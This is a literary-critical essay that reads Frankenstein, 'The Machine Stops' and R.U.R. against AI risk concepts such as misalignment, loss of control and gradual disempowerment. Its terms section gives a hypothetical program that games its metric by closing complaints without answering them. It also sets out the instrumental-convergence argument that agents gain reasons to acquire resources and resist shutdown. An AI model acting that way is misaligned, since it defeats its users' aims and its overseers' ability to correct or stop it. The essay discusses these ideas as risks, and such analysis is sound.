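# Frankenstein, "The Machine Stops" and R.U.R. as early warnings about AI

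## The three works and what each one describes

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) regularly cite three works of fiction as early warnings about it: Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). All three predate the electronic computer. In each, people make something they expect to bring great benefits, and people die as a result, a handful in Shelley's novel and nearly the whole species in Čapek's play. Older stories follow a similar pattern. In Greek myth, Prometheus moulds human beings from clay or, in the more common version, steals fire for them and suffers for it. In some Jewish legends, the Golem, a clay servant, outgrows the control of the rabbi who gave it life. In Goethe's ballad, the sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to fetching water and does not know the word that stops it.

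Shelley began *Frankenstein* in 1816, at eighteen, after Lord Byron proposed to a party of friends near Geneva that each of them write a ghost story. The London firm of Lackington published it anonymously on 1 January 1818 and printed 500 copies. Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, discovers how to give life to dead matter, builds a huge man-like being and runs from it as soon as it wakes. The Creature, whom Shelley never names, learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family, but people react with horror wherever he shows himself. He kills Victor's young brother William and frames a servant, Justine, who is hanged for the murder. He then asks Victor for a female companion. Victor agrees but destroys the unfinished female because he fears the pair would have children. In revenge, the Creature murders Victor's closest friend and then his bride. Victor hunts him into the Arctic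 and dies aboard an explorer's ship, where the Creature mourns him and says he will burn himself to death.

Shelley revised the 1818 novel in 1831. According to the Marymount University annotations to *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, Victor brings the outcome on himself through hubris in the original but is at the mercy of fate or chance in the revision. The 1818 text therefore works better as a warning to makers, because its Victor could have acted otherwise.

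Forster's story, a reply to the utopias of H. G. Wells, came out in *The Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909 and again in his collection *The Eternal Moment and Other Stories* in 1928. Most of humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small standard room. A worldwide automated system, the Machine, supplies air, food, medicine and a kind of video call through which people trade second-hand ideas. Vashti is content with this life, but her son Kuno is not. He finds a way to the surface without permission and sees people living there before the Machine's mechanical agents drag him back. The underground population then loses the use of the respirators it needs to visit the surface, and most people welcome the change. A religion grows up around the Machine. Small faults appear and go unrepaired because the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, has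 itself broken down and nobody alive knows how to fix it. When the Machine finally stops, Vashti and Kuno die with the civilisation it kept alive, though the people on the surface remain.

*R.U.R.* takes its title from a company, Rossum's Universal Robots, which makes artificial workers on an island and sells them everywhere. The Prague publisher Aventinum printed the play in 1920. The city's National Theatre postponed its opening to 25 January 1921, but an amateur company in Hradec Králové had not been told and gave the world premiere on 2 January. Helena Glory arrives at the factory hoping to free the Robots and ends up engaged to its general manager, Domin. The English stage text, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, puts ten years between that scene and the next act. By then Robots do the world's work and human births are falling. Helena secretly burns the formula for making Robots just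 as their revolt reaches the island. They kill everyone there except Alquist, the head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Without the formula, the Robots cannot make more of their own kind, and Alquist cannot recover it for them. At the end, two Robots who have fallen in love each offer to die in the other's place, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

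English-speaking audiences saw a shorter version of the play. Nigel Playfair, who adapted Paul Selver's translation for the British stage, cut around sixty lines, including most of Alquist's final speech, which left less of the hopeful part. The Theatre Guild based its New York production on Playfair's version and gave 184 performances from October 1922. John Corbin's review in the *New York Times* was headlined "A Czecho-Slovak Frankenstein", so critics were interpreting Čapek's play in light of Shelley's novel from its first weeks in English.

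The play also introduced the word "robot". In an article for the newspaper *Lidové noviny*, Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef, a painter and writer. It comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed on their masters' land, which derives from *rab*, "slave". The founder's name plays on *rozum*, "reason", so the company's name combines reason and servitude.

### How far the works concern automated systems

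Two of the three works hardly concern automated systems, if "automated" means machinery that runs without a person operating it. In Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus*, Victor gathers bones from charnel houses and other material from "the dissecting room and the slaughter-house". He makes the Creature about eight feet tall because small parts were slowing him down. Lightning does not bring the Creature to life, as it does in later retellings, and Victor refuses to explain his method so that nobody can repeat what he did. The Creature has an animal body and a mind, and he is neither programmed nor given a function to perform.

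Čapek's Robots are also biological rather than mechanical. Old Rossum went to the island to study marine life and found a substance that behaved like living matter but had a different chemistry. His nephew saw a way to get rich from it. The factory has kneading-troughs for skin, vats for livers and brains, and bobbins for spinning nerves, and workers assemble the parts much as they would in a car plant. The Robots look so human that Helena mistakes Domin's Robot secretary for a woman and pities her for living so far from the rest of the world.

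In other respects, the Robots are closer to current AI than the Creature is. They are a cheap, all-purpose commercial product. A plot summary from Seton Hill University, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, notes that Robots run the assembly lines on which the company makes more Robots, and that they remember everything but think of nothing new. The managers insist that Robots do not "like" anything and that paying them would therefore be absurd. But the cast list in David Wyllie's translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.* includes a head of the "Institute for Robot Psychology and Behaviour", so the company evidently expects Robots to behave in ways that need study.

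Only Forster describes an automated network, and much of it is familiar today, including the video calls and the distaste for meeting anyone in person. It is much less clear that the Machine is intelligent. In *Radium Age AI*, a survey of thinking machines in early science fiction, Glenn (2022) asks who programs it and finds no clear answer. The Machine fetches Kuno back from the surface, which looks purposeful, but a thermostat's behaviour is purposeful in the same sense. This makes the comparison awkward, because the created beings in *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* clearly have minds but involve almost no automation, while the automated Machine may have no mind.

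Readers of the period also had stories that came closer to AI. Samuel Butler had already imagined machines that evolve faster than people. In Adeline Knapp's "The Discontented Machine" (1894), one of the stories Glenn collects, a cutting machine in a shoe factory becomes conscious and demands wages. In Michael Williams's "The Mind Machine" (1919), revolutionaries try to use living machines to seize a worldwide power company, but the machines turn on them as well and drive humanity out of the cities. Lionel Britton's play *Brain* (1930) puts a giant mechanical brain in charge of human affairs. Judged only by technical resemblance, any of these is more clearly a story about AI than *Frankenstein* is. If Shelley, Forster and Čapek are useful here, it must be for how they portray the relations between a maker, the thing made and the people who live with it, and they differ a great deal on that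 point.

| | *Frankenstein* | "The Machine Stops" | *R.U.R.* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing made | One living being | A worldwide automated network | Artificial workers in huge numbers |
| Maker | A student working in secret | Earlier generations, whose part in it people have forgotten | A company working for profit |
| Who depends on it | Nobody | Everyone underground | Industry all over the world |
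| What fails | The maker's care for what he made | The Machine's ability to repair itself, and people's ability to repair it | The workers' obedience |
| Who dies | Victor and five people close to him | The underground population | Every human being except Alquist |

The works differ most in who depends on whom. In *Frankenstein*, the Creature depends on Victor, the only person able to give him a companion, while Victor could have lived well without the Creature. In "The Machine Stops", the people underground depend on the Machine even for air, and only the few who live on the surface do without it.

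### Terms from the study of AI risk

AI risk is the possibility of large-scale harm from AI systems, up to human extinction or a lasting loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace a system that affects them. This definition applies whatever the system's motives, so it covers both a system that resists every attempt to shut it down and a docile one that nobody dares to switch off because hospitals depend on it.

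Misalignment means that a system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. It differs from a breakdown because a misaligned system may work very well at the wrong thing. Suppose a firm wants satisfied customers but rewards a program for every complaint it closes, and the program learns to close complaints without answering them.

A misaligned complaints program is a nuisance. The argument for expecting worse from more capable systems is called instrumental convergence. It holds that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Suppose one system's only goal is to prove theorems and another's is to keep a warehouse stocked. Both have a reason to acquire computers and money, which would help them, and to prevent anyone from turning them off, which would stop them from reaching their goals. Neither needs to hate people or love life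 to have these reasons. Whether a particular system acts on them depends on how far ahead it plans and on what other aims weigh against them.

Gradual disempowerment is people's slow loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. It can happen without such an agent or a revolt. Employers listen to workers, and governments to taxpayers and soldiers, partly because they need them. If AI systems do the work instead, employers and governments will no longer need these people and may well stop listening to them. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving misalignment would not by itself prevent it.

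### Three kinds of danger

In *Frankenstein*, the harm comes from what the Creature wants and from his ability to act on it where Victor cannot reach him. The parallel with AI is a system that escapes its developers' control and pursues its own aims. "Misalignment" fits only loosely, because Victor never gives the Creature a task he could get wrong. Victor expects gratitude instead: "A new species would bless me as its creator and source". Instrumental convergence fits worse, because the Creature kills out of misery and revenge and in the end chooses to die, rather than collecting resources or guarding his survival as a means to some further goal.

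The danger in Forster's story is that people cannot live without the Machine. Most of humanity already lives inside it, so the danger does not depend on its escaping, and most of the deaths happen because it stops working. Gradual disempowerment describes the earlier part of the story fairly well. People give up the surface, then first-hand experience, and finally the idea that human beings made the Machine and might change it. The description no longer fits once the Machine breaks down. Forster's ending leaves out the possibility that a society could lose its influence to AI systems that never fail, while its members might stay fed and housed.

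The danger in R.U.R. is a workforce that replaces people and then overthrows them. By the time the Robots besiege the factory, they have spent ten years making human labour unnecessary, and people have begun to stop having children. This makes the revolt possible, because the Robots already do the work that keeps society running. Neither of the other two works has this sequence, since Victor has only one being to fear in Frankenstein and the Machine never rebels in "The Machine Stops".

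A safeguard against one of these dangers can be useless against another. A locked laboratory and a more responsible Victor Frankenstein might have prevented the harm the Creature did. A lock would not have helped Vashti, who needed spare parts and someone who still knew how to fit them. The Robots' makers could hardly have confined them, because the company's whole business was shipping them to customers all over the world.

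## Frankenstein: how a created being escapes its maker's control

Victor Frankenstein loses control of the Creature in stages, and at most of them he could have acted differently. The first comes long before the Creature wakes. In Shelley's 1818 text, Victor makes his discovery alone and tells nobody. He then works for nearly two years in a room at the top of the house, separated from the other apartments by a gallery and a staircase. Two professors at Ingolstadt had followed his earlier studies with interest, and either could have questioned this project. His father writes to ask what is occupying him, but Victor does not tell him.

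Nobody can stop Victor's experiment, because nobody else knows about it and he does not need anyone's help. Robert Walton, the explorer who takes Victor aboard in the Arctic and writes down his story, is just as ambitious. Walton knows he is rash, and he tells his sister that he wants a friend to "approve or amend my plans", but in the end his frightened crew restrains him. When ice traps the ship, the sailors demand that he sail south as soon as it opens, and Walton gives in, although Victor calls them cowards. The sailors can stop the voyage because they know the danger and Walton cannot sail without them.

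Victor plans only for failure. He prepares himself for "a multitude of reverses" and consoles himself that even an imperfect attempt might help a later one succeed. He gives no thought to where a living Creature would stay, who would teach him or how to restrain him if he proved dangerous. He considers beginning with something simpler than a man, but decides against it because his first success has made him overconfident. Starting with a simpler animal might have been the easiest safeguard, since Victor would have learned how he reacts to a living result from one he could keep in a cage.

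Victor runs when the Creature wakes. The Creature finds him in his bedroom, lifts the bed curtain, makes some sounds and stretches out a hand, none of which is clearly threatening. Victor takes this as an attempt to hold him and spends the rest of the night in the courtyard. He had worked on the Creature's face for months and already thought it ugly, so the Creature's looks cannot fully explain his panic. In the morning he brings his friend Henry Clerval home, finds the rooms empty and claps his hands for joy. He treats the disappearance as the end of the matter, although a being of unknown character and enormous strength is loose in a university town. Victor then falls ill for months, and even after he recovers, he neither searches for the Creature nor tells Clerval about him. An early search might well have succeeded, because by the Creature's later account he spent his first days in the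 forest near Ingolstadt, cold, hungry and barely able to tell one sense from another.

### What the Creature learns unsupervised

The Creature educates himself in a hovel built against a cottage in the German countryside. Through a gap in the boards, he watches the De Laceys, the family of French exiles who live in the cottage. He first learns the words for fire, milk, bread and wood by matching sounds to things. When Felix, the son, teaches his language to Safie, the young woman he loves, the Creature follows the lessons and learns faster than she does. Felix reads to her from a history of fallen empires, so the Creature also hears about conquest, property and law. In the woods he finds a bag containing *Paradise Lost*, a volume of Plutarch's lives of Greek and Roman statesmen, and Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. The coat he took from the laboratory contains Victor's journal of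 the four months before the Creature's creation, from which he learns who made him and how much the result disgusted his maker.

So far the Creature has harmed nobody. He stops stealing the family's food when he realises how poor they are, and he gathers firewood for them at night. He introduces himself first to the blind father, who receives him kindly. Then the others come home, and Felix beats him with a stick. The Creature could easily have killed Felix but runs away. When the family abandons the cottage, he burns it down. On the road to Geneva he pulls a girl out of a river, and the man with her shoots him.

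The Creature's first victim is Victor's brother William. He comes across the boy and hopes to raise him as a companion, supposing that so young a child will have no prejudice against him. But William screams and threatens him with the name Frankenstein, and the Creature strangles him. He then plants the boy's locket on Justine, the family's innocent servant, who is hanged for the murder. The Creature says he learned how to do such mischief from "the lessons of Felix", which he had overheard in hiding while Felix explained human society to the woman he loved.

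Victor could still have limited the damage. He sees the Creature in a flash of lightning near the place where William died and is certain at once that it killed the boy. He tells his father and his other brother that he knows the murderer and that it is not Justine, but he does not say who it is. He reasons that people would think him mad and that nobody could arrest a being who climbs the cliffs of Mont Salève. Both reasons are reasonable, and the Creature is carrying the journal that would have been some of Victor's best evidence. But even if the Creature was never caught, a confession might have cast some doubt on the case against Justine, and it would have warned Clerval and Elizabeth, Victor's fiancée, that something was hunting the people he loved.

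### The female and the fear of a new species

When the two finally talk, on a glacier above Chamonix, Victor has more bargaining power than he realises, because the Creature wants a female companion and only Victor can make one. In return, the Creature offers to leave Europe for the wilds of South America and never be seen again. He says the pair would not compete with people for food, since he lives on acorns and berries and kills no animals. Victor agrees, then puts the work off for months, half hoping that an accident will destroy the Creature and free him from the promise. He then sets up a laboratory in a hut in the Orkney Islands, where he again works alone.

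There Victor thinks through objections he should have raised on the glacier. The female would be a reasoning being, and she "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". The two might hate each other. Worst of all, they might have children, and "a race of devils" might threaten the whole human species. Victor tears the unfinished body apart while the Creature watches at the window.

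The first objection is a good one, because one being's promise does not bind another. The last is more doubtful. An editor's note at Romantic Circles, a scholarly site on the literature of the period, connects the phrase about devils with Victor's later relief at belonging to "a race of human beings" and calls the premise racist. Victor condemns children who do not exist because of a single killer, who became violent only after people had repeatedly attacked him. He also never considers making a female who cannot bear children, although he chooses her organs.

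Nathaniel Dominy, an anthropologist, and Justin Yeakel, a biologist, nevertheless came to Victor's defence in *Frankenstein and the Horrors of Competitive Exclusion* (2017), a short paper in the journal *BioScience*. Competitive exclusion, as Pacific Standard's *Victor Frankenstein* explains it, is roughly the principle that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same resources if one has even a slight advantage. Dominy and Yeakel tested Victor's fear with the Lotka-Volterra competition model, a standard pair of equations in ecology. With H for the number of humans and C for the number of Creatures, its usual form is:

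dH/dt = rH × (1 − (H + aC)/K)

dC/dt = sC × (1 − (C + bH)/L)

*r* and *s* are the rates at which the human and Creature populations would grow with unlimited room. *K* and *L* are the largest numbers of humans and of Creatures that the land could feed if the other species were absent. One Creature uses as many resources as *a* humans, and one human uses as many as *b* Creatures. Humans die out if *bK* is smaller than *L*, so that a few Creatures can multiply in a world full of people, and *aL* is larger than *K*, so that a few people cannot recover in a world full of Creatures.

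Dominy and Yeakel used human population densities from 1816 and varied several parameters. Dominy said in Science Focus' *Frankenstein's monster would destroy humanity in 4,000 years* that a founding pair could drive humanity to extinction "in as little as 4,000 years". This is the fastest outcome rather than a forecast.

How fast the Creatures multiply depends on how much they must compete with people, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the land could feed a billion of either species, the Creatures would grow by 2% a year in an empty world, and b is 0.8, meaning that each person takes up four-fifths of the room a Creature needs. Among a billion people, the first Creatures would then grow by only 0.4% a year, and two would take about 3,300 years to become a million. If b were 0.95, this would take about 13,000 years. In a region with no people, it would take less than 700.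 So the exile to South America, which looks like a safeguard in the novel, would probably have helped the Creatures multiply, because they would have had fewer people to compete with there.

The Creature's diet has the opposite effect. Dartmouth (2016), the university where Dominy works, notes that his food and chosen refuge suggest different ecological needs from ours. If the two species ate different things, a and b would both be small. With both at 0.3 and the same limit of a billion for each species, neither dies out, and each settles at about 770 million. That would still be a terrible loss of nearly a quarter of the human population. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Dartmouth's *Professor Dominy’s new paper* (2016), calls Victor's decision prudent because it averted our extinction. That holds only if the Creatures would compete strongly with us, which the Creature denies.

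Victor could reply that he cannot check the creature's denial, and that its promise to live on acorns would not bind its descendants. This seems right. Even a fairly small chance of losing the whole human species may be reason enough to refuse. It is less clear that the ecological argument is Shelley's. In UC Merced's *The Real Horror of 'Frankenstein'*, Yeakel says the book is steeped in ecological ideas that were not named until about a century later. But Victor imagines people living in terror of a violent race, and he says nothing about food running short. The novel contains the fear that a new species will replace humans, and Dominy and Yeakel add competition for food as the mechanism.

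### Revenge, pursuit and the magistrate

Even if Victor is right to refuse, he handles the refusal badly. The companion was the only thing the Creature wanted from him, so once Victor has destroyed her in front of the Creature, he has nothing left to bargain with. The Creature tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master", and promises to be with him on his wedding night. Soon afterwards he strangles Clerval. Victor assumes the threat is against his own life, though the Creature has so far killed only people close to him. On the wedding night Victor sends Elizabeth to bed alone while he searches the inn's passages with a pistol, and the Creature kills her.

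Victor waits until then to tell his story to someone with official power. A criminal magistrate in Geneva hears him out and at first half believes him. The magistrate says he would gladly help, but the being Victor describes seems able to defy anything he could do, and months have passed since the murders began. Before Justine's trial, Victor had used nearly the same argument to convince himself not to speak. Geneva's institutions have had no chance to prepare because the one person who knew about the danger kept it to himself.

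After that Victor hunts the Creature across Russia and into the Arctic, but the Creature decides where the hunt goes. The Creature carves messages into trees and stones so that Victor will not lose the trail, and once leaves him a dead hare to eat.

### Forbidden knowledge or neglect

The more familiar reading is that Victor looked into something people should leave alone. The 1818 text contains evidence for this. Victor refuses to reveal his method and tells Walton to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". He also calls any study "unlawful" if it weakens a person's affections, though that standard could also apply to a demanding job.

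In a new introduction to the 1831 edition, Shelley describes the vision from which the story grew and says how frightful it would be for a human being to "mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator". She also adds a speech in which Walton says one man's life matters little compared with the knowledge he seeks, and Victor responds by asking whether Walton shares his madness. According to an annotation on Hypothesis, a tool for commenting on texts, Walton credits Victor with exceptional powers of mind more openly in this edition than in the earlier text. This makes Victor's story look more like the fall of a great man who was too ambitious.

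These additions do not settle the question, however. The same passage of the introduction also describes the maker abandoning his work, running from it in horror and hoping that the spark of life will go out if he leaves it alone. The revision also gives fate a larger part, which makes it a strange warning against seeking knowledge. The preface to the 1818 edition says that readers cannot fairly draw any conclusion against a philosophical doctrine, but this is weak evidence of Mary Shelley's intentions because, as she recalled in 1831, her husband Percy wrote the preface. Victor still wavers as he dies, advising Walton to avoid ambition even in science and then adding that "another may succeed".

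On the rival reading, Victor's fault lay in what he failed to do after the experiment, not in the experiment itself. The American political theorist Langdon Winner makes this argument in the final chapter of *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a study of the idea that technology has slipped out of human control. His key evidence is the title page, where Shelley quotes Milton's Adam asking God whether he had asked to be made. Winner reads the novel as being about things people create without enough care for what becomes of them. He points out that the Creature argues his own case at length, and that Victor admits on the glacier, for the first time, that a creator has duties towards his creature.

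Winner thinks a whole culture now shares Victor's problem. People want an invention so that they can have its benefits and stop thinking about it, which is why he calls technology a "license to forget". He also notes that Victor first believes his work will be perfect, and then believes it is a disaster and nothing can be done about it. Neither belief gives Victor a reason to go back to the laboratory and look after what he has made.

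Winner is generous to the Creature in his plot summary, saying that he "unintentionally" caused William's death. In the novel, the Creature does grab the boy's throat to silence him, but he has just called William his first victim, and afterwards he claps his hands in triumph. Winner also writes that Victor goes to a nearby town after the creation and tells an old friend his troubles. In the novel, the friend, Clerval, comes to Ingolstadt, and Victor tells him nothing. This second error weakens Winner's own case, because Victor is more negligent if he hides the problem from his closest friend than if he asks for help.

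The French philosopher Bruno Latour made a similar argument about environmental politics. In "Love Your Monsters", Latour (2014) says that Victor's crime was abandoning the Creature, which he compares to giving up halfway through a child's education. He quotes the Creature's claim that "misery made me a fiend". Latour wants environmentalists to stop treating unexpected consequences as a punishment for inventing things. He thinks they should expect such consequences, and that whoever starts something should have to follow its effects to the end. On this view, Victor's neglect is more specific than a lack of affection, since it consists of failing to track what his experiment does after it leaves him.

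In *Artificial Life After Frankenstein*, published under the name Botting, the political theorist Eileen Hunt asks what obligations humanity has to the artificial creatures it makes, including learning machines, and what rights those creatures have. According to Publishers Weekly's review, she interprets the Creature as an early example of artificial intelligence and traces his destructiveness to his abandonment. Her question differs from Latour's because a maker could watch a creation closely for everyone else's sake and still treat it cruelly.

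Much of the evidence for the neglect reading comes from the Creature himself, a weakness its supporters tend to overlook. He says he was benevolent until people mistreated him, but he says this when he wants something from Victor. Victor, who once gave in to him, later warns Walton that the Creature is eloquent and not to be trusted, though Victor has his own reasons for saying so. But the Creature is the only witness to his good deeds at the cottage, and he has confessed to murder and to framing an innocent woman.

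The De Laceys are among the kindest people in the book, but all except the blind father react to the Creature with terror or violence. So even a devoted Victor would have had to win a place for him in a society that hated the sight of him. Victor might have persuaded a few people, such as Clerval and his own family, to accept him, but it is hard to say whether that would have been enough for the Creature.

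In *Love Your Scapegoats*, the Australian writer Clive Hamilton objects to Latour's use of the story. He argues that the novel would work as a parable of environmental politics only if someone rewrote the plot. In his version, the true maker is Victor's chemistry professor, who glories in the monster, and Victor is only an anxious assistant who runs away. Hamilton rejects the idea that the people behind dangerous technologies are too frightened of them. *Frankenstein's Problem*, a 2018 address to an information systems conference, welcomes the turn towards care but dwells on how ambivalent care can be. A maker may care for a creation and still not be the right person to decide what becomes of it.

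On balance, the 1818 text better supports reading *Frankenstein* as a warning about neglect than as a warning about forbidden knowledge. Victor's discovery of the secret of life does not itself cause any deaths. The deaths begin nearly two years after he uses it, and in that time he does nothing about the Creature, though he had many options. The case for forbidden knowledge is strongest for the second Creature, because Victor has a serious reason to think that no amount of care afterwards would make the experiment safe.

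### How far the parallel with AI goes

The Creature's education is the part of the novel that best fits AI. Victor builds the Creature's body and brain, but the Creature learns speech, reading and an understanding of law from whatever language it encounters. The developers of a language model (an AI system that learns to predict text) choose its structure, its training text and the procedure by which it learns. They do not write separate code for translating Portuguese or finding a fault in a program, and they find out how well the model does these things by testing it. Like the Creature in Felix's lessons, the model acquires harmful abilities along with useful ones, so learning to explain how a lock works also teaches it a good deal about picking one.

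Winner noticed the problem in 1977. He quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who argued that a programmer can set up an evolving system whose limits are unclear even to the programmer, and so cannot take full responsibility or credit for the result. Minsky was defending the possibility of creative machines, but Winner asks what would stop such a program from "developing a lethal edge", and answers that the programmer certainly would not. Minsky's example matches AI better than anything in Victor's laboratory does, because the loss of control comes from how the system learns and doesn't require a monster.

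The comparison with AI has limits even here. Victor runs out of the room when the Creature comes to life, and for two years he has no idea that it can speak. AI developers keep records of what they train on, can remove some of it, and can test a model before anyone else uses it. If they miss a dangerous ability, it is because their tests were too narrow or too late, which is a more ordinary failure than Victor's.

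Victor's lack of a plan for success also has a modern counterpart, though Hamilton's objection applies to it. Victor fled from his creation, whereas AI companies sell the systems that work, update them and build larger ones. The big developers also publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, which is more planning than Victor did. They could still repeat part of his mistake by preparing carefully for a system that disappoints and only vaguely for one that does everything they hoped for. A company can be very attentive to its product and still have no good answer to who could stop it from being used, or when.

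Victor doubts that the female would keep the Creature's promise, because she had not agreed to it. Developers can likewise infer little from one model's good behaviour about a successor trained in a different way, so they have to test the successor afresh. An exact copy of a model, however, starts with the same dispositions. Dominy and Yeakel's figure of 4,000 years is irrelevant to AI because a program can be copied. It needs no mate or childhood, and how fast it could spread depends mainly on the computers available to run it. Their work is still relevant to AI because the humans in their equations die out without anybody hating them, which is closer to instrumental convergence than anything the Creature does.

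The parallel with AI fails when it comes to the creature's motives. He says he kills because he is lonely and people have wronged him, so a kind maker could have prevented it. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that an AI system would become dangerous because its developers were cold to it. In ordinary use, conversations don't change a model's trained parameters, so a model that users insult does not build up resentment from one conversation to the next. The complaints program from the first section would go on closing complaints unanswered even if its owners were fond of it. Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on mistreatment either.

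The remedy depends on why a created being escapes control. Recognition and companionship address a grievance, but they do not fix a badly chosen goal. The makers have to find and correct that error, which may mean switching the system off. Readers who take the Creature's side against Victor have understood the novel well, and this may lead them to the wrong conclusion about AI.

Defenders of the parallel reply that once a model can predict text, developers train it towards a particular character, using written principles, example conversations and ratings of its answers, and that this resembles bringing up a child more than writing a program. On this view, Victor ran away just when he should have started bringing up his creature. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters* made an early version of this point when it linked OpenAI, then a young organisation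 working on safer AI, to Latour's idea of technology as a child who needs constant tending.

The reply does show that the maker is still responsible. A model's dispositions depend partly on what its developers do after it has become capable, and careless developers will probably produce worse ones. But the reply does not show that kindness is what matters, because training strengthens whatever behaviour the developers reward, and affectionate people can reward the wrong thing. Parents also start with a child who already wants affection and company, as the Creature did before anyone had taught him anything. Developers cannot assume that a model wants these things, or that the character it shows in training will persist in situations that training did not cover.

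The Creature's upbringing is not very reassuring on that last point. The De Laceys unknowingly gave him an excellent moral education. He admired their gentleness and learned from Plutarch to love virtue and hate vice. He would have passed a test on right and wrong the day before he killed William.

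## "The Machine Stops": how dependence on an automated system becomes fatal

The disaster in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) builds up over generations, mostly through choices that seem sensible to the people making them, rather than through a single decision as bad as Victor Frankenstein's. The story begins in a small six-sided room, where Vashti, who lectures on music, sits in a motorised armchair. She has buttons for food, clothes, hot baths and literature, and others that connect her with her friends. If she feels ill or cannot think of a word, she looks in the Book of the Machine, an instruction manual that tells her which button to press.

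Vashti finds her bed too large but does not complain, because every bed in the world is the same size and a different one would require vast alterations to the Machine. The plate on which she sees her son Kuno does not show fine changes of expression, but she thinks the picture "good enough", just as people have long accepted artificial fruit without the bloom of a real grape. Each substitute is slightly worse than the thing it replaced, and eventually nobody remembers the originals well enough to object. Making everything uniform and putting up with small losses both do great damage once the Machine begins to fail.

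### How people come to need the Machine

This society treats physical strength as a defect. The system destroys newborns who look likely to grow strong, supposedly out of kindness, since an athlete would be miserable spending life in an armchair. When Vashti boards an airship to visit Kuno, a man ahead of her drops his copy of the Book. At home the floor would have lifted it back to him, but the gangway has no such mechanism. He feels his arm to find out why it failed, and Vashti treads on the pages as she boards.

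The contempt for direct experience is more dangerous, because it removes people's only independent check on what they learn through the Machine. During her visit, Vashti tells Kuno that only ferns and a little grass can still live on the surface, and gets him to admit that no airship has detected higher forms of life and no lecturer has discussed them. When he says he has seen someone living there, she decides he is mad.

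Part three covers the years after the visit. The Central Committee, which nominally governs the Machine, announces the abolition of respirators, and hardly anyone minds. A few lecturers complain that they have lost access to their subject, then discover that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when compiled from other lectures. A celebrated lecturer warns his audience against "first-hand ideas" and recommends studying the French Revolution through a long chain of authorities, each reporting what the next one thought. His listeners applaud, since they already feel that losing the respirators was a gain. The harm becomes clear only at the end of the story, when people in the dark tunnels scream for respirators they no longer have.

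The people who tend the Machine do so with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The better each of them knows his own job, the less he understands his neighbour's, and nobody understands the whole. The builders left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a part of them, so nobody can trace a fault from one part of the Machine to another.

People also begin to worship the Machine openly, so saying that it is failing becomes a kind of blasphemy. When Kuno tells Vashti that the Machine is stopping and that he knows the signs, she bursts out laughing and does not ask what they are.

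By then, Kuno has learned how the Machine deals with disobedience. He had built up his strength by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room, found an old ventilation shaft and climbed out without a permit into a grassy hollow in Wessex. By his account, the Mending Apparatus closed the gap he had made in the tunnel and sent long white worms up the shaft. They took his respirator, wound themselves round his legs and dragged him underground, along with brushwood, fern and anything else they could move. A woman who lived on the surface came to help him, and a worm killed her by piercing her throat.

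Kuno thinks something evil was at work, but the Machine also took ferns and brushwood, which it would have no reason to do if it were hunting a rebel. A repair routine that finds a leak and clears away everything loose around it might behave this way. Forster leaves the question open. The woman dies under either explanation, since a machine that treats people as debris can kill them without having any goal that concerns them.

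The authorities can punish dissent with Homelessness, which means putting the offender out on the surface to die. The bones of people expelled after a Great Rebellion still lie around the exits as a lesson to others, and Vashti considers the Machine merciful for sparing her son. Yet the narrator does not blame the Central Committee, saying that it only announces changes and is yielding to a pressure whose source nobody knows. An opponent of the Machine therefore has nobody to persuade or overthrow who could give a different order.

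### From a fault in the music to total failure

Vashti first notices trouble when she hears a gasping sigh in her music. Forster uses her complaint to show how a complaints procedure can hide a general failure. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus promises to deal with the fault shortly. When Vashti threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts no personal complaints and that she must complain through the body she is complaining about. She then asks whether anyone else has complained. The committee refuses to answer, so she cannot tell whether the fault is confined to her room or affects the whole system.

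Nobody fixes the sighing sound in the music, and in time Vashti hears it as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. They judge each fault by how much it bothers them, not by what it might indicate about the Machine, so a long series of warnings alarms nobody.

Then the beds fail to appear, on the same day all over the world. People cannot get used to doing without sleep, so they start looking for a saboteur to kill. The committee calms them by confessing that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The public responds with sympathy, though this should be the most frightening news in the story, because people were relying on that apparatus to fix all the earlier faults. A famous lecturer says it has treated everyone so well that they should wait patiently for it to recover.

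As the light and air get worse, the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to study the workings of the central power station, which is in France. This is the story's only attempt to train anyone, and it comes when there is almost no time left. In the final pages, the whole communication system fails at once, during one of Vashti's lectures. The sudden silence kills thousands of people who have heard the Machine's hum since birth. Vashti's door still opens because its simple hinge does not depend on the power station. She sees people fighting in the tunnel and falling on the live rail, and she shuts the door again. The light then fails, followed by the air.

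None of this requires goals or malice on the Machine's part, only enough worn parts and nobody able to replace them.

### Wells and the critics

In the preface to his *Collected Short Stories* (1947), Forster described the story as a reaction to one of the "earlier heavens" of H. G. Wells. Critics usually take this to mean *A Modern Utopia* (1905), in which Wells imagines a comfortable, efficient world state with a central index that tracks every inhabitant. Forster keeps the worldwide scale and the comfort, and asks what its people would be like after a few centuries.

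Forster's reply is not entirely fair to Wells, who insisted that a modern utopia must keep changing. Wells also required the members of his governing class, the samurai, to spend at least seven days a year alone in wild country, without books or weapons. Vashti could not have done this. Wells had seen that comfort might make people helpless and had included a safeguard against it, so Forster's story works better as an attack on comfort than on Wells's book.

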